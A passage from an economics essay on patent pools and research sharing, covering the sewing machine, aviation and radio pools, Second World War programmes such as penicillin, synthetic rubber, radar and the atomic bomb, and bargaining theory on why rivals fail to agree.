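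The manufacturers were still not free to sell after they settled with Howe, because they sued each other over patents on other parts of the machine. Singer had to defend more than 20 lawsuits, and Howe was sued too. One case brought by the manufacturer Grover & Baker produced 3,575 pages of testimony.

The deadlock broke in October 1856, when most of the owners were in Albany, New York, for a trial. Orlando Potter, president and lawyer of Grover & Baker, proposed a pool of four members: his company, Singer, Wheeler & Wilson, and Howe. Together they owned the patents on all the core parts. Howe objected at first, since he lived on licence fees and had no machines to sell. The others won him over by promising $5 for every machine sold in the United States and $1 for every one exported. They also agreed that the pool would have at least 24 licensees.

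Members paid the pool $15 a machine. The pool set some of this aside for future lawsuits, paid Howe his royalty and divided the rest among all four members. Outsiders who bought a licence got no share. The members went on competing for customers, though critics accused them of fixing prices. They usually licensed anyone who did not simply want to copy a member's machine. The pool lasted until its last patent expired in 1877.

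The sewing machine pool's fees fit the pricing theory. Howe alone had charged $25, while the pool charged its members $15 for the whole set of patents and cut this to $7 in 1860. A Singer machine cost $125 at the time, so the difference was large enough to affect buyers.

Mossoff regards the pool as a great success. Wheeler & Wilson's sales more than tripled between 1856 and 1858 despite a severe recession, and Singer's rose from 883 machines in 1855 to 262,316 in 1876. Mossoff stresses that the patent owners formed the pool themselves, without any new law and while courts were still willing to grant injunctions. But other changes also helped. Singer had started letting customers pay in instalments, and it advertised heavily. Its sales had already tripled between 1855 and 1856, although the pool existed only for the last few weeks of 1856. Rising sales also do not show that the machines were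 improving.

Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation*, measured innovation in sewing machines by patents and by how many stitches a machine could sew per minute. They needed the second measure because firms in a pool might apply for fewer patents just because they no longer need them for lawsuits, which would not explain a slower rise in sewing speed. Both measures suggest that the pool discouraged innovation, especially by its own members. Progress slowed once the pool formed and picked up again only after it ended.

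The recovery in invention after the pool ended in 1877 suggests that the pool had discouraged it. But the pool ended because its patents had expired, so inventors may have returned because the basic technology was now free. That might have happened even if the patents had never been pooled. Early improvements may also have been the easiest to find, which could help explain the earlier decline but not the later recovery.

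The pool also seems to have changed what outsiders worked on. Anyone who designed a better lockstitch machine still needed the pool's permission to sell it, and the pool sued often. Lampe and Moser (2011), in *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, found that new firms turned towards chain-stitch machines, which avoided the main patents but made seams that unravelled more easily. This suggests that the pool shifted work from the technology it covered to substitutes, whereas theory predicts a shift the other way.

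Mossoff's account is mostly about selling machines and the measurements are about improving them, so the two are compatible. The pool let manufacturers sell what they had already invented without constant lawsuits, but it may also have weakened the competition to invent something better.

### The Manufacturers Aircraft Association

The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered a way of keeping an aircraft level by twisting its wings and moving its rudder together. Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead of twisting the wings. The Wrights sued him in 1909, claiming that their patent covered the flaps too, and the litigation continued until 1917. According to the usual account, this dispute held back American aviation until the country entered the First World War and the government forced the two sides into a patent pool.

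Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that the patents did not stop anyone from making aircraft and that government officials invented the hold-up. Barnett (2016), in *The Anti Commons Revisited*, checked almost all their primary sources and largely agrees with them.

The court orders against Curtiss had little practical effect. A judge ordered him to stop in January 1910, but an appeals court suspended the order in June. After he finally lost in January 1914, Curtiss changed a feature of his design that the court had not considered and kept building while the Wright company sued again. New manufacturers also kept entering the industry, at least 52 in 1910 and 64 in 1911, according to figures that Barnett cites. The number of entrants then fell every year, to 19 in 1914. The market was small and crashes were common, which could also explain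 the fall, so these figures neither prove nor rule out that the patents did harm.

Katznelson and Howells put most weight on the government's power as a buyer. Under a law passed in 1910, a patent owner could seek money from the government but could not stop it from using an invention, and a court extended this protection to government contractors in 1914. Firms could therefore sell to the army and navy without the Wright company's permission. Between 1909 and 1917, the military bought 232 aircraft from Curtiss and 26 from the Wright company.

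This protection covered only part of the market for most of the dispute. Military purchases made up about 31% of American aircraft sales in 1914, 15% in 1915 and 35% in 1916, before jumping to 94% in 1917. The Supreme Court then decided in 1918 that the 1910 law did not protect contractors, and Congress restored their protection a few months later.

In December 1916, the Wright company's successor was asking manufacturers for 5% of sales, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. In March 1917, Congress gave the military $1 million to buy aircraft patents or take them by compulsory purchase. The Wright side and Curtiss soon agreed to join a pool, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Each member paid $200 an aircraft, of which $135 went to the Wright side, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. The agreement capped total royalties at $2 million each for the Wright side and Curtiss, and the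 government later had the royalties halved.

In a summary of their case published by Oxford University Press (2014), Katznelson and Howells say that the pool left the owner of the Wright patent with a royalty of only 1%, which they see as possible abuse by a dominant buyer. On this view, the government used the supposed deadlock as an excuse to get patents cheaply. But a government about to order thousands of aircraft would want low royalties even if the deadlock were real, so its motive does not show that the deadlock was invented.

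The two companies had tried to end the dispute themselves by discussing a merger in 1916, but they reportedly dropped the idea because they feared an antitrust case. They merged in 1929 as Curtiss-Wright. This supports Barnett's view that owners usually find a way out of such disputes, though it also shows that the way out may remove a competitor.

American aviation was behind Europe's by 1917. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), notes that almost every American airman in combat flew an aircraft of European design, but he finds little solid evidence that the patent lawsuits were to blame. Government spending is a more obvious cause. From 1908 to 1913, France and Germany each spent $22 million on military aviation, while the United States spent $430,000. The older view that the lawsuits held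 back American aviation still has defenders, including Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), a blog post that disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main claims.

Production figures cannot show whether the pool helped, because the war began at the same time and output followed military orders. American factories built more than 14,000 aircraft in 1918 but only 263 in 1922, when the pool was still in place.

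Members of the aircraft pool had to contribute their future aircraft patents as well as their existing ones. Other members could use these patents without paying, unless arbitrators decided that an invention was exceptional and deserved a royalty. Each member therefore had less reason to pay for research into ordinary improvements, as did the firms in the joint venture example that shared results but not budgets.

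The Justice Department sued in 1972, arguing that the agreement reduced competition in research, and the association gave up the pool under a settlement in 1975, after 58 years of operation. Aircraft had improved enormously in that time, but military orders and government laboratories had paid for much of the work, so the pool may have mattered less than it would have in an ordinary consumer industry.

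### Radio and the creation of RCA

The radio dispute came closer to a true deadlock. Marconi's company owned a patent on a vacuum tube that had two working parts and could detect radio waves. Lee De Forest added a third part. By 1912, engineers had realised that his tube could also amplify signals and generate the continuous waves needed to transmit speech. AT&T, the telephone company, bought most of the rights to De Forest's tube.

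Marconi sued De Forest in 1915. The court ruled the next year that De Forest's tube infringed Marconi's patent, and Marconi admitted infringing some of De Forest's. Neither side appeared able to make the better tube without the other's patents.

Barnett reports that Howells and Katznelson question this deadlock too. They point out that the 1916 ruling covered only the detection of radio waves, so De Forest could still sell his tube for other uses, and he advertised it for them. Barnett mostly agrees, but found that the court extended its order to amplifiers in 1917. A 1919 decision went against De Forest's transmitting tubes, and a 1922 decision returned to the narrower reading. A company deciding in 1919 whether to build a factory would therefore have had good reason to worry.

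Earlier, when the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy had taken over private radio stations and promised to protect its suppliers from patent claims. This let manufacturers combine the best inventions regardless of who owned them, and they learned to make vacuum tubes in large numbers. But the protection was temporary, and patent owners could sue again after the war.

In 1919, General Electric was negotiating to sell its powerful long-distance transmitters to Marconi, whose parent company was British. US Navy officers did not want a foreign company to control American radio, and they urged General Electric to help set up an American one. That October, General Electric created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over the business and patents of Marconi's American subsidiary.

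RCA still lacked AT&T's rights to De Forest's tube. In January 1920, the Navy asked General Electric and AT&T to find a solution, and in July they agreed to license each other's radio patents. RCA shared in these rights. Westinghouse, which owned important patents on receivers, joined the group in 1921. Manufacturers in the group could now build modern radios without fear of lawsuits from other members. The patent on Marconi's tube was due to expire in 1922 in any case, but De Forest's main patents ran for a few years longer.

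The companies also divided up the business. AT&T got telephone service and most transmitters, while General Electric and Westinghouse made receivers for RCA to sell. This went much further than the sewing machine pool, whose members all sold competing products. A company barred from selling in another's field has little reason to do research there. The companies kept their laboratories, but the agreement ended some of the research races between them as well as the lawsuits.

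The companies had not planned for broadcasting, which became popular just after they signed. They argued about who had the right to run stations and sell equipment for them, and went to arbitration. AT&T withdrew from broadcasting in 1926 and sold its main station to RCA. RCA also sued many receiver makers outside the group for infringement, and in 1927 began offering them licences at 7.5% of sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year, which small firms could not afford.

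The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against the group in May 1930. The suit ended in November 1932 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA, and the companies' licences to each other became non-exclusive. General Electric and Westinghouse had to wait two and a half years before they could compete with RCA in making radios. RCA kept its patents and could continue licensing them.

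The decree therefore undid much of the division of the market without bringing back the patent deadlock. This was possible because companies can license their patents to each other without also agreeing to stay out of each other's markets.

The decree's effect on research is hard to judge. RCA spent heavily on electronic television in the 1930s, racing a rival inventor, Philo Farnsworth, from whom it had to take a licence in 1939. But RCA had started its television work before the decree.

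### Pools in 20 industries

Three famous cases are too few to show what pools usually do. The 1930s are a better period to study, because American officials were unusually tolerant of agreements between competitors. In 1931 the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement among oil companies to share their refining patents. Antitrust enforcement weakened further during the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic recovery programme. Barnett lists seven new pools in oil refining alone between 1930 and 1939.

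Lampe and Moser studied pools that firms formed in 20 industries during this period. They compared patenting in narrow technical fields that included a pool's patents with patenting in related fields that did not, before and after the pool began. The Depression lowered research in both groups, so it should not distort the comparison much. Written Description's *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012) reports that the August 2012 version of their study found a 16% fall in patenting in response to a pool. In the version published in 2016, the fall was 14%.

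The decline came mainly from fields where a pool combined competing firms' substitute technologies. This fits Lerner and Tirole's distinction, though their main result concerned royalties. Competitors with substitute patents have no legal deadlock, since each can make its product without the other's patents. If they pool the patents anyway, each has less to gain from improving its own method and taking the other's customers.

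The comparison could exaggerate the effect if inventors moved from the pool's field into a related one, as they seem to have done when they turned to chain-stitch machines. If each field would normally produce 100 patents and a pool shifted eight of them to the related field, the pool's field would have 92 and the related field 108. The pool's field would then have about 15% fewer patents than the related one, even though the total had not changed. Firms may also be more likely to form a pool when a technology has matured and research is about to slow anyway.

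Fewer patents might be a good sign if rivals had been duplicating each other's work. But this defence of patent pools is weaker where the pooled technologies were substitutes, because customers benefit when firms compete to improve different methods.

The 1930s results may not apply to modern pools. The New Deal pools faced few of the limits placed on modern ones, so they are better evidence of what competitors do when they can pool whatever they like. Since the 1990s, American antitrust authorities have approved pools for technologies such as digital video after the owners agreed to include only essential patents and to let members license their own patents separately. Barnett counts at least 38 arrangements among three or more owners of technology patents since the authorities relaxed their rules in 1995.

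## What happened when wartime governments pooled rivals' research?

During the First World War, American officials pushed aircraft makers into a patent pool and protected the Navy's radio suppliers from patent claims. Those measures mainly let manufacturers use existing inventions. In the Second World War, governments also got rivals to share ongoing research.

In the United States, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency led by engineer Vannevar Bush, oversaw much of this research. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, explain that its first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign because the government could license their inventions to competitors and not to them. Under revised terms, a company had the first right to patent what it invented, and the government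 got a free licence for military use. OSRD kept the stricter terms for medical research and for the large university laboratories it funded.

Companies also worried that sharing would break antitrust law. In 1941, Attorney General Robert Jackson announced that he would not prosecute industry committees approved by the government's defence production office, as Time magazine reported. In June 1942, Congress let the head of the War Production Board exempt particular arrangements from antitrust law if the war required them.

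### Penicillin

Penicillin was a promising drug in 1941, but few companies were racing to make it. Howard Florey's team at Oxford had purified it but could not persuade British companies to produce enough for trials, so Florey took the problem to the United States. American drug makers also hesitated, because chemists already knew of the molecule and nobody could expect a strong patent on it. A company that built a plant to grow the mould also risked a competitor finding a way to synthesize the drug chemically.

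OSRD's Committee on Medical Research brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together in late 1941. The companies kept their own laboratories but agreed to report their progress to the committee, which could pass information on with its owner's permission. Merck and Squibb agreed to share results with each other in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them in September. The committee negotiated antitrust waivers for this kind of cooperation. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, supplied better strains of the penicillin mould and a cheap way to feed it, so the companies could get some of the most useful knowledge without relying on a competitor.

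The companies paid for their early work on natural penicillin themselves. Gross and Sampat attribute their participation to patriotism, reputation and competition. Once trials went well, the War Production Board found scarce equipment for them and recruited about 20 companies to build large plants, some with government money. The Board also controlled who received the drug, and most went to the armed forces.

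In 1942, penicillin output was about 40 million units a month, enough to treat around 40 patients. American companies made about 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The cost of producing 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

It is hard to say how much of this came from sharing. Companies also had a new reason to build plants, because the armed forces wanted all the penicillin they could get. OSRD had more power to pool research in a separate project to make synthetic penicillin, where it could compel participants to license their patents to each other at reasonable royalties. That project produced no usable method during the war, though its results helped chemists develop improved penicillins in the 1950s. The chemistry was much harder than anyone had expected, so the failure is weak evidence against pooling. But the possibility that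 the project might succeed reportedly made some companies slower to invest in growing the mould.

After the war, the companies went back to competing. Few patents covered natural penicillin, so many firms could make it and the price kept falling. Several companies turned to new antibiotics that they could patent, such as Terramycin, which Pfizer began selling in 1950.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber supply. The United States made barely 8,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber in 1941, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008), and most of it was unsuitable for tyres.

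An agreement from the late 1920s determined who owned much of the synthetic rubber technology. Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German chemical company I.G. Farben agreed to share some research and stay out of each other's main business, according to *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate (Solo 1959). This gave Standard a share in Buna S, a German synthetic rubber that worked in tyres, and Standard took over the American rights in September 1939. American tyre companies were developing similar rubbers, and in 1941 Standard sued one of them, Goodrich, for infringement.

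On 19 December 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American owners pooled their patents in the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. Time gave much of the credit to pressure from the Justice Department. Companies that contributed their patents on tyre rubber could use everyone else's for free. Standard and the four largest tyre companies exchanged technical information through a committee, and in March 1942 the industry and the government agreed on a common recipe. The government paid for the plants, covered the companies' operating costs and bought the rubber.

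The rubber programme's planned capacity rose from 40,000 long tons a year in May 1941 to 805,000 by mid-1942, according to Hucks (1947), who worked for the programme. (A long ton is slightly more than a tonne.) The plants took time to build, so output was only about 22,000 tons in 1942, but it reached 232,000 tons in 1943, 763,000 in 1944 and 820,000 in 1945.

The companies shared information about butadiene, the main ingredient, less freely. Solo reports that they had to request it through a single part-time technical adviser, who also settled their patent disputes. A company could request only what it already knew a competitor had. The government also paid each producer a royalty of one-eighth of a cent a pound, which the companies divided according to whose patented methods each plant used.

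Suppose a plant makes 100 million pounds of product a year using only its operator's own methods, so the operator keeps the whole $125,000 royalty. A competitor's method might save half a cent a pound, or $500,000, but the government would get that saving because it covers the plant's costs. The operator would lose money by switching because it would have to give the competitor some or all of its royalty.

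Solo also criticises how the government paid for research. The government covered companies' costs whether or not they achieved anything, and a company earned the same royalty whether it improved its methods or did nothing. He concludes that the government had confused paying for research with giving companies a reason to succeed at it. Morris (2017), who follows the research programme up to 1956, also judges it a failure. He argues that it was better at improving existing rubbers than at inventing new ones, and that vigorous competition would have produced more innovation.

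Later events partly support the view that pooling weakened the incentive to invent. The US wartime rubber programme helped develop a more durable tyre rubber in the late 1940s, but Goodrich's own research produced a close copy of natural rubber in 1954. Goodrich relied on a new kind of catalyst that the German chemist Karl Ziegler had discovered, so the programme may have missed this invention for reasons unrelated to pooling. During the war, the United States mostly needed large quantities of a rubber that chemists already knew how to make, so a weak incentive to invent did less harm then than in peacetime.

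The Justice Department still had concerns about competition after the pooling. In July 1942, its antitrust chief, Thurman Arnold, warned that officials with ties to an earlier oil-industry patent pool were favouring Standard's group over outsiders. Solo thinks the large companies dominated because they had created the programme and the government had too few experts to judge their advice. By the time the government sold most of the plants in 1955, operators had been able to build their own patented changes into the plants they ran, which gave them an advantage over other bidders.

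### Radar

Britain and the United States had developed radar separately and in secret. In 1940, Britain took the lead in microwave radar with the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of short radio waves that allowed accurate radar sets to fit into aircraft. But Britain was under attack and could not produce enough sets. It offered its secrets in return for access to American industry, according to Imperial College London (2015).

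A mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took a magnetron to the United States in September 1940, along with blueprints and prototypes of other technologies. Britain shared its secrets without bargaining over each one, and the Americans disclosed much of their own work, though they refused to share an advanced bombsight. Britain gained more by sharing the magnetron than by protecting it, because it could not produce enough equipment using the invention on its own.

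OSRD's predecessor then set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. Companies such as General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse supplied parts and exchanged engineers with the laboratory. The government paid for the research and owned most of the resulting patents. Representatives of the laboratories and the armed forces met every month to compare new inventions and settle conflicting claims. The companies had little to fear from antitrust law because they were sharing at the government's request and mainly through the government's laboratory.

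By 1945, the American military had bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment. British scientists worked alongside the Americans throughout the war, even after Britain had handed over its main secret. The Radiation Laboratory closed after the war, and its staff published much of what they had learned in a 28-volume series that any company could use.

### The atomic bomb

Britain was less willing to share when it thought it could finish alone. In the summer of 1941, a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, while Bush and other American science advisers were still unsure whether to continue their own research. That October, Roosevelt proposed a joint project to Churchill. Andrew Brown writes that the British were unenthusiastic because they believed they were ahead in the science and underestimated how much the bomb would cost to build.

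The United States entered the war in December 1941 and greatly expanded its project. In July 1942, Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British work, warned Churchill that Britain's early lead was losing its value and that Britain would soon have little to contribute to a merger. Britain now wanted a joint project, which the Americans no longer needed. In September, General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. In a comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog post *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), his biographer Robert Norris writes that Groves immediately restricted what the British could learn. In early 1943, the Americans limited the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war.

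A simple example shows why both sides changed their minds. Suppose two separate projects are worth 100 in total and a joint project is worth 120. A leader that expects to gain 70 by working alone will refuse an equal split of 60 each, while a laggard that expects 30 will welcome it. If they change places, their views of the equal split also reverse. Both could still gain from a joint project if the leader got 75 and the laggard 45.

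The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb on unequal terms. According to its preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), pooling the work would be faster, and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. The United States bore most of the cost. Each government promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war, a condition that Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* traces to the British draft.

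Bargaining strength only partly explains the agreement, since the Americans could probably have finished the bomb without Britain. Roosevelt also wanted to keep a close ally, and he overruled advisers who preferred to share less. British scientists then joined the American project, including about two dozen at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, so pooling the research also helped a future rival. The first test took place in July 1945, but nobody knows how much later it would have happened without the British.

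According to a US State Department record, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, unless they jointly decided to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and his successor, Harry Truman, did not treat the promise as binding. In August 1946, Congress passed a law that stopped almost all sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013).

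Britain therefore restarted its own project and tested a bomb in October 1952. It had meanwhile given up its veto over American use of the bomb in exchange for limited information. Broad cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and again had something to offer. The merger had paused Britain's separate effort for a few years, and Britain could resume it because its scientists had brought home much of what they had learned.

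### One buyer, guaranteed payment and a shared enemy

These programmes were a small part of the wartime research effort. OSRD spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, which produced nearly 8,000 inventions. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) finds that this research created clusters of technology firms across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. But this is an effect of public research spending, not of pooling. Ten universities received 61.5% of OSRD's money and the ten largest company contractors received 12.5%, so much of the work did not involve commercial rivals.

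OSRD also often kept competing projects going while sharing information between them. In May 1942, it was supporting five methods of making material for the atomic bomb, and it dropped the weaker ones only as results came in. More than 100 companies and institutions supplied compounds for testing in its search for malaria drugs, and companies could submit their secrets in confidence. This approach preserved several chances of success while reducing duplicated work.

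Sharing was less risky for the companies because the government was their main buyer and wanted everything they could produce. A firm could teach a competitor how to make rubber or radar sets without worrying about losing customers during the war. In peacetime, rivals usually compete for many of the same customers, as Sematech's members did even with government money and a common threat from Japanese firms.

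Because the government guaranteed payment, companies could recover their costs without winning a race. This guarantee worked best when the government knew what it wanted to buy, but the rubber programme suggests that it may weaken the incentive to invent. Companies in a commercial race rarely have one, so each depends on keeping some advantage over its rivals.

The common enemy made delay dangerous for everyone and was the main reason Britain and the United States shared atomic research. Most of that sharing ended within a year of Japan's surrender. In an ordinary commercial race, each company's main threat is its rival, and it may gain if that rival is delayed.

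Some peacetime problems involve a common threat but lack the other conditions. Gross and Sampat point out that climate research has to serve many users with different needs, and that private companies would have to adopt much of the technology. The American programme for Covid-19 vaccines came closer to wartime conditions, because the government paid for research and ordered doses before it knew which vaccines would work. But the programme funded several companies to develop separate vaccines instead of merging their projects.

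## Why do rivals so often fail to agree, even when both would gain?

Commercial rivals have to agree on terms themselves, whereas wartime governments paid for research and bought the results, which left companies little to bargain over. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will choose the arrangement with the largest joint gain, whatever legal rights each starts with. In the illustrative race between two firms, that arrangement is the joint plan, which is worth 0.730 to them together, compared with 0.608 if they race. Their rights and bargaining strength would affect only how they divide the extra 0.122.

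Many rivals race even when a deal would benefit both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) studied a similar puzzle about war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so two governments should both prefer an immediate settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fight. Each has reason to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength, and neither can be sure the other will keep a deal. Both problems also arise in research, and firms that stay out of the deal can cause a third.

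### When both sides expect to win

In the illustrative race, each firm's position is worth 0.304. If each overrates its own position by 20%, each wants at least 0.365, and together they want the whole 0.730 available to split. If they are any more optimistic, no split satisfies both. A firm would make an error of this size if it thought its rival's success rate was 0.45 a year when it was 0.70, and few firms know a rival's laboratory well enough to rule that out.

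Fearon describes a similar disagreement before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence, but it could not convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to attack. A research team has the same problem if it can prove that it is close to success only by showing how it got there.

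Hidden information may not explain all such disagreements. A rational leader who meets an unexpected refusal should conclude that the other side is stronger than it seemed, but Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way. Some firms may likewise stay overconfident whatever they learn about a rival.

Milestone payments, which the buyer owes only if the project reaches a stated result, can help when the two sides disagree about its chances. Suppose a project would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Its owner puts the chance at 60% and a rival puts it at 30%, but owning the project is worth an extra 10 to the rival because it ends the race. The owner wants at least 60 and the rival will pay at most 40, so no fixed price works. The rival could instead offer 15 now and 80 on success. The owner would value this offer at 63, and the rival would expect to pay 39.

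The buyer then has little incentive to finish the project, because it keeps only 20 of the 100. By its own estimate of the odds, it would drop the project if finishing cost more than 6. Johnson & Johnson was already developing a surgical robot when it bought Auris Health, another maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion in milestone payments. It tested the two projects against each other and then combined them, and Auris's robot missed its milestones. In 2024, a Delaware judge found that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise to support the robot as it did its other priority devices, and awarded Auris's former owners more than $1 billion. Johnson & Johnson appealed.

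Milestone payments also work only if the research continues. If a deal closes the laggard's laboratory, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded. The firms could instead tie the payment to the leader's success, but a laggard that underestimates the leader's chances will also undervalue that payment.

### Hidden outside options

Firms can also miss a good deal when neither is overconfident. Suppose a rival's exit is worth 50 to the leader. Staying in the race is worth either 10 or 40 to the rival, with equal chance, and only the rival knows which. If the leader offers 40, the rival always accepts and the leader gains 10. If it offers 10, the rival accepts half the time, so the leader gains 20 on average. The leader therefore offers 10, and half the time the race continues even though both would have gained from any price between 40 and 50.

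The leader could avoid the waste by always offering 40, but it would earn less. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), however, show in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when both sides have private information, no set of bargaining rules can secure every worthwhile deal unless an outsider adds money. They assume that the two values are independent, that each can lie anywhere in a range, that the ranges overlap, and that either side may refuse to take part.

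Suppose the leader's value for the rival's exit and the rival's outside option are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both name a price at the same time, and they settle at the midpoint if the leader's price is higher. A leader with a value of 60 does best to name 48.3, and a rival with an outside option of 40 does best to name 51.7. They fail to agree, although a deal would have made them better off by 20 in total. Across all the possible values in this example, they agree only if the total gain is at least 25.

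Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rules would give the two a larger average gain in this case. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains. Private information is therefore more likely to prevent a deal when the benefit is small. To secure every deal, an outsider would have to contribute at least 16.7, as much as the two sides would gain on average.

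A neutral party could instead set a price in advance and let each side accept or refuse. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that this loses at most half the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. In the example, where the medians are equal, a price of 50 secures three quarters of the possible gains. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, argue that the two sides can avoid the loss entirely if they dislike risk enough. A start-up with a single project may dislike risk more than a large company with many.

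Shared ownership can also make the parties more honest. Someone who will certainly sell has a reason to overstate the asset's value, and someone who will certainly buy has a reason to understate it. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with roughly equal shares can avoid the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem, because each may end up buying or selling. But racing firms rarely start as equal partners, and they may have the same trouble agreeing on the price of the shares.

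### Showing a secret in order to sell it

A buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth before hearing it, but after hearing it may not need to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. A patent reduces the problem because the owner can reveal the invention and still stop others from using it, but unfinished research usually lacks this protection.

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, consider an inventor with little money and an idea that others can easily copy. The inventor can ask the buyer to sign a contract before seeing the idea, with the payment depending on how well it works, or reveal the idea first and negotiate afterwards. Baker, Lee and Mezzetti (2008), in *Intellectual Property Disclosure as ‘Threat’*, explain that revealing it first can work, even though the buyer could copy it without paying, because the inventor can threaten to tell the buyer's competitor.

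Suppose two producers in the market from the licensing examples both have a unit cost of 50, and an inventor shows one of them how to cut it to 20. That producer earns 1,344 if it alone uses the method and 711 if its competitor learns it too, so it should pay up to 633 to stop the inventor from sharing it. It can make the payment conditional on the competitor not getting the method, which keeps the inventor from selling the secret twice. Anton and Yao find that an inventor can expect a sizable share of the idea's value this way.

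This answer is less useful to a firm that wants to exchange secrets with the only other firm in its race. There may be no other company that could use the idea, and revealing it to one would create a new competitor. Baker and colleagues summarise a 2000 model by Claude d'Aspremont and others in which two firms in a patent race bargain over unfinished research. The less informed firm gets all the knowledge and keeps the whole gain from sharing it. If the better informed firm expected this result, it would have little reason to negotiate.

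The most valuable discoveries may also be the hardest to negotiate over. In Anton and Yao's model (*Little patents and big secrets*, 2004), inventors with weak legal rights protect large inventions mainly through secrecy, because whatever they disclose helps imitators.

Rivals can give the technical details to an escrow agent, a third party that releases them once the buyer has paid. They can also ask an independent expert to inspect both projects and report only how advanced they are, but the expert can check only what the firms choose to show. Baker and colleagues note that knowledge sharing is hard to verify, so a partner may learn from the other side while withholding its own best results.

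Some field evidence suggests that better protection makes agreement easier. Joshua Gans, David Hsu and Scott Stern found in 2008 that start-ups became significantly more likely to license their technology once the patent office had allowed their patents. If nothing hindered bargaining, the timing of that decision should not have mattered much. But a patent both makes disclosure safer and settles doubts about what the buyer is getting, so the study does not isolate the effect of Arrow's problem.

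### Trusting a rival after stopping

A firm that stops its research may be unable to start again, which weakens its position if its rival later tries to cut the agreed payments. Suppose staying in the race is worth 30 to the laggard, and the leader offers 45 to end it, in three yearly payments of 15. After a year, the laggard's researchers have left and restarting would be worth only 5. The leader could then offer 5 in place of the remaining 30. If the laggard expects this, it expects only 20 in total from the deal and refuses.

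The leader could pay the whole 45 at the start, but then the laggard could keep the money and continue racing. An escrow agent can solve both problems by holding the 45 and releasing 15 after each year that the laboratory stays closed. The leader cannot take the money back, and the laggard would lose more by restarting than it could gain.

This kind of escrow works only if the agent can tell whether research has stopped. An empty factory is easy to recognise, but a few people can continue some kinds of research in secret. A court can also refuse to enforce the contract if the contract violates antitrust law.

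Fearon describes the same problem in disputes over territory that would give its new owner a military advantage. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. In Fearon's model, war happens only if the states cannot divide the transfer into small steps, because each small step would change their strength too little to be worth fighting over.

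His argument therefore applies to some research deals better than to others. Two firms can close their laboratories one team at a time, or exchange test results in batches, with a payment at each step. They cannot do this when the whole advantage is a single idea that takes five minutes to explain, or when a key team will resign together. Companies can also enforce agreements in court. Governments usually can't, as Britain learned when the United States stopped sharing atomic research in 1946. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's two reasons to states racing to build advanced AI and describes the commitment problem as the more dangerous one.

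Firms competing for a winner-take-all prize that they cannot divide could still share the income from it, or draw lots and let the winner continue alone. The harder part is making the loser accept the draw. For this reason, Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems rather than a separate obstacle to agreement.

A partner may be able to enforce a deal without a court. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a firm licenses its knowledge to outsiders to punish a partner that breaks its promises. It can keep licensing the same knowledge until one outsider turns it into a product. If each outsider has a 20% chance of doing so, ten of them give an 89% chance that at least one will. This threat can support honest research partnerships, but Baker and colleagues warn that it can also help firms stick to an illegal agreement to divide markets.

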